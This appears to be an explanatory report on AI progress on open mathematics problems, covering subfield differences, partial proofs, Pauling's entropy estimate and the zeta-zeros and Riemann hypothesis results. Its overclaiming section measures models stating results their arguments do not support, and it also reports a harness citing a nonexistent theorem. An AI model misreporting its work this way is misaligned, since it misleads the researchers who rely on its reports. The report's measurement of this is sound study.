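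The explanation based on attempts has stronger support. After OpenAI announced its ten August results, Alpöge gave the same problems to Claude Fable 5 with a generic prompt and no internet access. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that the model solved five of them within a day. All five were outside combinatorics, in operator algebras, arithmetic circuits, quantum games, lattices and convex geometry. A model that was already available could solve these problems, but nobody had reported it doing so before OpenAI's announcement. The five successes don't imply a 50% rate on open problems, because Alpöge already knew that AI could solve all ten.

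The number of AI attempts on a problem also depends on how much attention the problem gets. In September, Tao warned that even a rumour about someone's work on a problem could trigger "a massive amount of AI-powered effort" (quoted in Willison 2026). Such effort produced the Navier–Stokes result in a subfield where few papers report AI use. AI's share of solutions can also rise because people stop trying. Alon has solved a few dozen Erdős problems in his career, but he told Quanta Magazine that there was "no point anymore" once AI started to solve them.

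More attempts can't make up for a model that is too weak. The computer scientist Henry Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on the quantum problem a month before OpenAI's announcement, but it made little progress.

Uneven disclosure may matter a great deal for ordinary papers, but it can't explain differences between subfields in a test that records every attempt. It also matters little for famous problems, because laboratories are keen to announce those solutions.

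### Is AI mainly good at counterexamples?

In August 2026, *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) argued that AI had been strikingly successful at constructing counterexamples, and listed ten noteworthy conjectures that AI was said to have disproved that year. They include the unit distance conjecture and problems about probability and symmetry groups. The list can't be used to calculate a success rate because it doesn't include how many problems AI attempted. It also leaves out the proofs that AI found over the same period.

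There are good reasons to expect AI to have some advantage in finding counterexamples. Tim Gowers at first misheard the news and thought AI had proved the unit distance conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that the result was a disproof. He could imagine a computer trying many constructions and eventually getting lucky, but a proof seemed to him to require a major new idea. AI can also look for counterexamples to statements that people believe, while a mathematician might not want to risk months on such a search.

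The data don't support a general rule about how often AI systems find counterexamples rather than proofs. Counterexamples make up about a fifth of AI results on famous problems but more than half of those on conjectures from recent papers. The arXiv papers report more proofs than disproofs.

In Jenne and colleagues' test, counterexamples made up about 60% of the answers in each of the first two attempts, but only 35% in the third. Easy counterexamples were probably found first, although the third attempt produced only 17 answers, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

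Many of the early counterexamples were very simple, such as a loop of five points or five points that are all linked to each other. A count that combines these with the unit distance construction is a poor measure of what AI can do.

By the end of 2026, AI was good at proving general statements as well as finding counterexamples. Six of the ten results that OpenAI published in August are proofs of general statements, including Ehrhart's volume conjecture and new upper bounds on sphere packing. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP followed in November. Looking for a simple counterexample is still a sensible first step with a new conjecture, and AI makes that search easy.

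### Known techniques and new theory

A related claim is that AI only applies known techniques. In July 2026, Epoch AI wrote that this was true of even the most impressive AI contributions so far, and that developing new theory "from whole cloth" to solve a problem would be a significant step forward.

The claim is too strong if "known" means known to people working on the problem. Erdős problem 1196 asks how large, in a certain sense, a primitive set can be. This is a set in which no number divides another, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21. According to Physics World, mathematicians had worked on the problem for 60 years, usually starting from Erdős's formulation in terms of probability. Tao told Scientific American, in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, that everyone had begun with the same standard sequence of moves. GPT-5.4 Pro instead used a formula that was well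 known in related parts of mathematics, and Nature says its approach surprised specialists.

Yuen's reading of the proof about quantum games is similar. In these games, two players answer a referee's questions without communicating, but they may share entangled quantum particles. If they can't always win a single round, their chance of winning every round falls as they play more rounds at once. In 2016, Yuen proved that this chance falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of rounds. The new proof shows that it falls exponentially.

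According to thezvi, Yuen says the proof starts where his own paper left off, then uses tricks that operator theorists and functional analysts probably know "in some collective fashion". This broadly agrees with Epoch AI's description. But Yuen also saw a leap of intuition in the model's account of its reasoning, and he expected not to understand why the approach made sense, even after checking the calculations.

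Gowers proposes comparing proofs more precisely by counting the hints an expert would need to reconstruct each one. For the unit distance disproof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to build on Erdős's grid, and to use larger and larger number systems. Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short, and guesses that the list for Guth and Katz's proof about the number of distinct distances between points would be much longer, because that proof combined several surprising ideas. This makes the dispute a question of degree, although nobody has yet made the measure precise enough to use.

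The former mathematician David Bessis puts more weight on definitions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he recalls that his solution to a well-known problem in his field, the K(π, 1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, depended on a definition from a preprint he never submitted to a journal. He considers the definition the greater achievement. Solving a big conjecture used to be convincing evidence that somebody had invented new concepts like this, but Bessis argues that, because of AI, it no longer is.

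Jenne and colleagues found that their models introduced very few new definitions in their answers. This is weak evidence about what AI can do at its best, because a typical attempt cost only a dollar or two and, as the researchers note, new definitions are just one sign of originality.

Experts' comments on later proofs give mixed evidence for Epoch AI's claim. The European Mathematical Society connects the Navier–Stokes proof to an earlier human strategy, which supports the claim. Calegari's surprise at OpenAI's October result on the zeta function is some evidence against it, but a theorem can be surprising even if its proof uses familiar tools.

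Epoch AI's statement was a fair summary in July, but it may not apply to the November proofs. Number theorists had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, so the proof must contain either a new idea or a combination of old ones that they had all missed. Experts will have to extract the main ideas from a very long proof to find out which.

### Results outside combinatorics

Several major results suggest that AI's strength extends beyond combinatorics. OpenAI's model has settled two questions whose answers a short program couldn't check. In operator algebras, it disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain groups are uniquely determined by an infinite-dimensional algebra built from them. In group theory, it constructed a group that isn't sofic, which resolved a central open question. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate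 its multiplication as closely as we like.

Some results in number theory are also far from Erdős's elementary questions. According to Jin and colleagues, an unreleased version of Claude in August raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that are simple and lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Together with the Navier–Stokes proof and VP ≠ VNP, these results cover analysis, algebra and complexity theory.

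Some of these problems arguably have a combinatorial core. The definition of a sofic group involves permutations of finite sets, and a permanent is a sum over such permutations. The Navier–Stokes problem is different because the proof depends on precise cancellations between the terms of a differential equation.

The laboratories chose which of these results to announce, so the results don't establish that success rates are equal across subfields. But they make it unlikely that algebra and analysis are beyond AI in principle. Combinatorics' early lead is probably due in large part to the number of public problems it has, many of which weaker models could solve.

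### An experiment to separate the explanations

Current data can't separate several of these explanations, because the features they rely on tend to occur in the same problems. A problem with a short statement is easy to put on a public list, which attracts more attempts, and the list may include many neglected problems. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish how well a subfield suits AI from its disclosure habits or the kind of people who adopt AI first.

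A controlled experiment could separate most of them. Researchers could start with 200 open problems in combinatorics and 200 in the analysis of PDEs, then proceed as follows:

1. Before any system sees the problems, specialists record how many definitions each one needs, how much work people have done on it, and whether a program could check an answer.
2. One system attempts all 400 with the same budget, and the researchers publish every result. This removes differences in attempts and disclosure.
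3. The system writes each proof in prose before it tries to write it in Lean. Comparing the referees' verdicts with the Lean results shows how much Mathlib matters.
4. The prompt asks for a proof of a randomly chosen half of the conjectures and a disproof of the rest, and a second run swaps them. This shows whether the system is better at one kind of task or just tries it more often.
5. The referees note which subfield each important technique comes from, and whether specialists in the problem would have known it.

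At $300 per attempt, each run of 400 problems would cost $120,000, plus the referees' time. If the gap between the subfields disappeared among problems with similar statements and histories, the choice of problems would best explain it. If the gap remained, it could come from the mathematics itself or from the system's training. *How much has discovery accelerated?* points out that laboratories may spend more on training for some domains than for others. Outsiders can't test that possibility unless the laboratories disclose what they trained their models on.

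## What incomplete solutions show about where AI systems stop

Most AI attempts to solve open problems fail, but many of the failed attempts contain correct mathematics. On OpenProblemBench, the 82-problem test by Li and colleagues, the AI judges credited GPT-6 Astra with solving 14% of the problems on average and with substantial partial progress on another 70%. The unfinished answers often stop at the step where the argument has to cover every case at once.

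### Six kinds of shortfall

The examples in this table come mainly from OpenProblemBench, the second batch of First Proof and the trials of ProofCouncil. An answer can fall short in more than one way.

| Shortfall | Example |
|---|---|
| Special case only | Qwen3.8-Max proved a result about networks only when the network isn't too large |
| Finite evidence in place of a general proof | Three models used exact searches of finite number systems to classify a family of algebras |
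| Missing lemma | UCLA's harness based its answer to First Proof's coin problem on a false theorem |
| Exceptional case left out | Qwen3.8-Max didn't finish the case of number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0 |
| Easier problem answered by mistake | ProofCouncil misread 2 of the 21 problems that researchers reviewed |
| Correct argument, incomplete formalisation | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra assumed geometric facts in some of its Lean proofs |

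Finite evidence and exceptional cases both hindered AI models on a problem about Sklyanin algebras. Three numbers p, q and r define each of these algebras, and the problem is to determine when two different triples give essentially the same one. Several models guessed that the triples must be equal up to a common factor, possibly after swapping p and q. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash searched finite number systems and found useful examples, but they couldn't prove that no other triples match.

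GPT-6 Astra proved the result using invariants, which are quantities that must agree whenever two algebras are the same. One of these invariants loses information in number systems where 1 + 1 + 1 = 0, so the model used a different one there. A search over examples can easily miss the need for this kind of change.

A missing lemma can be a small gap or a fatal one. *First Proof Second Batch* reports that UCLA's harness, in its solution to the coin problem, attributed its main comparison theorem to the literature, but the referees couldn't find it there and constructed a counterexample. Adding detail couldn't have fixed that proof because the theorem was false. By contrast, GLM-5.3 left one property unproved in a problem about combining algebraic objects, and proving it would complete the answer.

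GLM-5.3-Flash failed on the same problem because it changed the framework. It proved the required equivalence for the modified objects but not for the original ones. This kind of mistake is hard to notice because the proof itself may be correct.

Nobody knows how common the formalisation shortfall is, because tests that accept only Lean proofs don't separate it from other failures.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has the opposite problem. It is complete in Lean, but people are still working out a readable version. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide written with three AI systems. The 22 November version still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright, so the guide by itself would earn only partial credit, even though the theorem is certain.

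### Checks that miss the gap

Even when an AI system tests its work carefully, it can repeat a mistake in the test. One problem on OpenProblemBench concerned ways of assigning numbers to the links of a network drawn on a one-sided surface, such as a Möbius band. Kimi K3 wrote a program to count these assignments and checked its results with a separate brute-force program. The two programs agreed because both used the same wrong convention. A check against a separate mathematical identity exposed the error.

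To avoid this, ProofCouncil replaces its critic, the part that checks proofs, with a fresh copy every three rounds. This helped on First Proof's problem 10, about von Neumann algebras. The critic with a memory of earlier drafts accepted the proof in seven rounds, but a fresh critic rejected it every time. The referees later agreed that the proof needed major revisions.

Fresh critics also make mistakes. On problem 8, a critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim missing from the papers the proof cited. In a later test described in *ProofCouncil*, GPT-5.5 Pro reviewed the same proof and partly identified the weak step, but asked for only minor revisions. It changed its verdict to major revisions after seeing the human solution. On the coin problem, the critic rejected every draft, including the final one, which the referees passed.

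These examples suggest that judging how serious a gap is can be harder than finding it. A model may identify a step that lacks a proof but treat the proof as routine, when that step contains most of the difficulty.

### Pauling's estimate

The OpenProblemBench question about Pauling's entropy estimate shows how far a partial result can be from a solution. The question concerns a network of n points, each with an even number d of links. An arrangement of arrows on the links is balanced if every point has as many arrows pointing in as out. In ice, the points are oxygen atoms, and the arrows represent the positions of the hydrogen atoms between them.

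Pauling's estimate treats the points as if they were independent:

1. The network has nd/2 links, so there are 2^(nd/2) ways to choose the arrows.
2. If the arrows are random, the chance that a given point is balanced is B/2ᵈ, where B is the number of ways to choose d/2 of the d links.
3. Multiplying the chances for all n points gives an estimate of 2^(nd/2) × (B/2ᵈ)ⁿ balanced arrangements.
4. Taking the logarithm and dividing by n gives the estimated entropy per point, log B − (d/2) log 2.

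For example, if five points are all linked to each other, d = 4 and the estimate is about 7.6 arrangements. The true number is 24, so the error in the entropy is about 0.23 per point. For nine points that are all linked, the error is about 0.19. A solution needs a bound on this error that holds for every n and shrinks to zero as d grows.

| Model | What it established | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
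| Qwen3.8-Max | The result when log log n is much smaller than the cube root of d | An argument for larger networks |
| Kimi K3 | A formula for the count in one structured family | An estimate needed to evaluate the formula |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | An exact way to rewrite the count as a sum of positive terms | A bound on the sum that works for every n |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Exact counts for a structured family | A general estimate, as it acknowledged |
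| GPT-6 Astra | An error of at most a constant times ((log d)/d)^(1/3), for every network | Nothing, according to all four judges |

Qwen3.8-Max's special case covers a very large range of networks. If d is 1,000, its cube root is 10, and log log n doesn't reach 10 until n has more than 9,500 digits. No computer could store a network that large. But the problem also includes the infinitely many larger networks that exist for any fixed d.

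GPT-6 Astra first tried several approaches, including entropy bounds and estimates for networks with large, fully linked blocks. It recorded that each one failed because either the error didn't shrink to zero or the argument covered only special cases. It then turned to the network's eigenvalues, n numbers that describe how a disturbance spreads along the links. A few eigenvalues can be exceptionally large, so it treated those separately and bounded the effect of the rest.

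A rough calculation shows why this can work for every n. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to nd. For any small number ε, at most n/(ε²d) of them can therefore be larger than εd in size. Suppose each exceptional eigenvalue adds up to about log d to the total error and each of the others adds about ε. The error per point is then about

ε + (log d)/(ε²d)

and n has disappeared. The two terms are equal when ε is the cube root of (log d)/d, which gives an error of the same order as GPT-6 Astra's bound.

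The other models had useful formulas, but the error in them was hard to control as n grew. An important part of the difference seems to be giving up an approach that can't reach the full result. ProofCouncil often got stuck trying to repair one gap, according to GPT-5.5 Pro's review of its logs. ProofCouncil's developers suggest running several independent attempts at once, which would cost much more.

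### How often models overclaim

An unfinished proof is much more useful if what is missing is clearly marked. Li and colleagues' judges recorded an overclaim whenever an answer contained a claim that its argument didn't support, such as a result presented as unconditional when it depended on an assumption. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash avoided this in its work on Sklyanin algebras by labelling the unproved step as a conjecture.

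The table gives the number of overclaims out of the answers for which each judge reached a clear verdict. Each model submitted 82 answers.

| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Kimi K3 as judge | GLM-5.3 as judge | Qwen3.8-Max as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 70 | 0 of 82 | 2 of 82 | 4 of 82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 76 | 3 of 82 | 6 of 81 | 4 of 80 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 of 82 | 33 of 82 | 60 of 82 | 54 of 82 |
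| GLM-5.3 | 8 of 25 | 13 of 82 | 59 of 82 | 57 of 80 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 16 of 30 | 16 of 82 | 61 of 82 | 52 of 77 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18 of 18 | 30 of 82 | 67 of 82 | 47 of 82 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25 of 82 | 60 of 82 | 76 of 82 | 62 of 81 |

All four judges counted fewer overclaims from the two OpenAI models than from any of the others. Three of the judges come from other companies, so a bias towards models with similar training can't explain the whole gap. Solving more problems doesn't fully explain GPT-6 Astra's low count either, because by every judge's count it left at least 67 of the 82 unsolved.

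The rates for the other models are much less certain. The share of GLM-5.3's answers judged to contain overclaims was 16% with Kimi K3 as the judge and 72% with GLM-5.3 judging itself. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a clear verdict on only 18 of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 82 answers, and it rated all 18 as overclaims. Because the other 64 are unresolved, the rate under that judge could be anywhere from 22% to 100%.

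The measure also counts a false claim to have solved the whole problem the same as a small exaggeration about how thoroughly the model tested a formula. No expert has checked the labels, so the exact rates in the table are less reliable than the broader finding that the OpenAI models described their work more accurately.

### Partial progress in repeated runs

If partial progress predicts a later solution, researchers could use it to choose which problems to try again. A little evidence comes from two offline runs of Qwen3.8-Max with different software, OpenCode and Claude Code. GLM-5.3 judged both runs.

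| Result in one run | Problems | Solved in the other run |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough with OpenCode | 6 | 1 |
| Less progress with OpenCode | 69 | 0 |
| Breakthrough with Claude Code | 4 | 3 |
| Less progress with Claude Code | 73 | 0 |

When the model solved a problem in only one of the runs, its answer in the other run was always graded a breakthrough. GLM-5.3 gave the lower grade of "nontrivial" progress to 62 of the OpenCode answers, and the model solved none of those problems in the other run.

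The numbers are very small, and GLM-5.3 may not have separated breakthroughs from solutions consistently. The runs also used the same model, so they can't show what a stronger one would do. GPT-6 Astra solved the Pauling problem, while Qwen3.8-Max, as judge, gave none of the other six models more than nontrivial progress on it. Adamczewski and Bloom's repeated attempts don't help either, because their test gave no partial credit.

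### The August bound on the zeta zeros

The best-known partial result that came shortly before a full solution dates from August 2026. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) raised the proven share of zeros that are simple and on the critical line from 5/12 (about 41.7%) to 67.2%. A simple zero occurs only once, unlike the zero of (x − 1)² at x = 1, which occurs twice.

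This result came from a failed attempt on the full hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. According to Anthropic, the model tried 650 ideas without success. After Sumner told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. One copy found that its assigned approach led nowhere but used the same mathematical object to get a bound of one half (Anthropic, *How the one-half result was found*, 2026).

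The proof builds on an argument that Hugh Montgomery published in 1973. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, he showed that the average multiplicity of the zeros is at most 4/3. If a share x of the zeros are simple, the others have multiplicity at least two, so the average is at least x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − x. Then 2 − x ≤ 4/3, so x is at least 2/3.

Montgomery's calculation adds up terms from pairs of zeros. He needed the hypothesis because if all the zeros are on the line, every term is positive, and he could safely drop the ones he didn't need. Zeros off the line can produce negative terms. Other mathematicians had recently shown that the rest of the calculation works without the hypothesis, and Goldston and Suriajaya had identified the negative terms as the remaining obstacle.

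Claude's proof deals with the negative terms together:

1. It takes N zeros in a certain range and combines their contributions into one large matrix.
2. Each zero on the line makes a positive contribution. Each symmetric pair of zeros off the line contributes at most one positive direction and one negative direction.
3. Known results about primes show that the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries is about N, and the sum of the squares of all its entries is about 4N/3.
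4. An inequality for matrices of this kind then shows that the number of simple zeros on the line is at least about 4N − 2N − 4N/3, or 2N/3.

A better choice of weights raises the share from 66.7% to 67.2%.

### From the August bound to the November proof

In August, Anthropic didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the full hypothesis. Even a bound of 100% wouldn't have proved it, because infinitely many exceptions could still make up a vanishing share of the zeros, just as perfect squares do among the whole numbers.

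Claude's paper gives another reason. The facts it uses about the zeta function are also true of some related functions for which the equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis is false, so those facts alone can't prove the hypothesis.

Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis just over three months later by a different route. Their proof builds on Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis in which function fields, number systems built from polynomials, replace the ordinary numbers. Stepanov used functions that vanish many times over at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so the new proof constructs one through a long chain of steps called theta lifts. In Rubinstein's guide, the hypothesis follows from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two other estimates.

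The first steps towards this proof date from 6 October, about two months after the August result. Alpöge had studied and re-derived the August argument, so it may have influenced him, but there is no clear sign that the November proof uses its matrix inequality. He had also recognised a weaker form of Stepanov's method in one of OpenAI's arguments, which seems closer to the November proof.

Anthropic and Maynard were therefore right about the August method, even though the full proof came soon after. The August bound was some evidence that AI could do original work on the zeta function, but poor evidence about which method would succeed or when.

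### What remains open about simple zeros

The November proof made the part of the August result about zeros lying on the critical line obsolete, but it didn't settle whether the zeros are simple. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the theorem is exactly Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, which puts the zeros on the line but doesn't restrict their multiplicity.

Earlier theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold unconditionally. One that Claude's paper cites implies that at least 67.9% of the zeros are simple. Bui and Heath-Brown's stronger 2013 theorem gives 19/27, or about 70.4%. Mathematicians expect all the zeros to be simple, but the hypothesis alone isn't known to imply this.

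### The lack of long-term data

No published study appears to track how many partial results by AI later lead to full solutions, or to compare how often AI makes partial progress in different subfields. Li and colleagues classify their problems by subfield but don't break down the partial results that way. METR collected data on improvements to bounds in sphere packing, number theory and combinatorics, but didn't understand them well enough to draw conclusions about the speed of progress.

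Famous examples can't fill this gap, because people pay more attention to partial results that came shortly before a full solution, as with the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. Green's problem 100 fits this pattern less well. It asks whether every group is sofic and whether every group is hyperlinear, a related property. OpenAI's non-sofic group settled the first question, but the second was still open when METR published its review in August.

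Li and colleagues' 82 problems would be a good starting point for a study. Researchers could give them to each new generation of models and compare the success rate on problems with an earlier breakthrough to the rate on those with only trivial progress. They would need to keep the earlier answers from the new models, or a later success might only show that a model had finished a proof begun in one of those answers.
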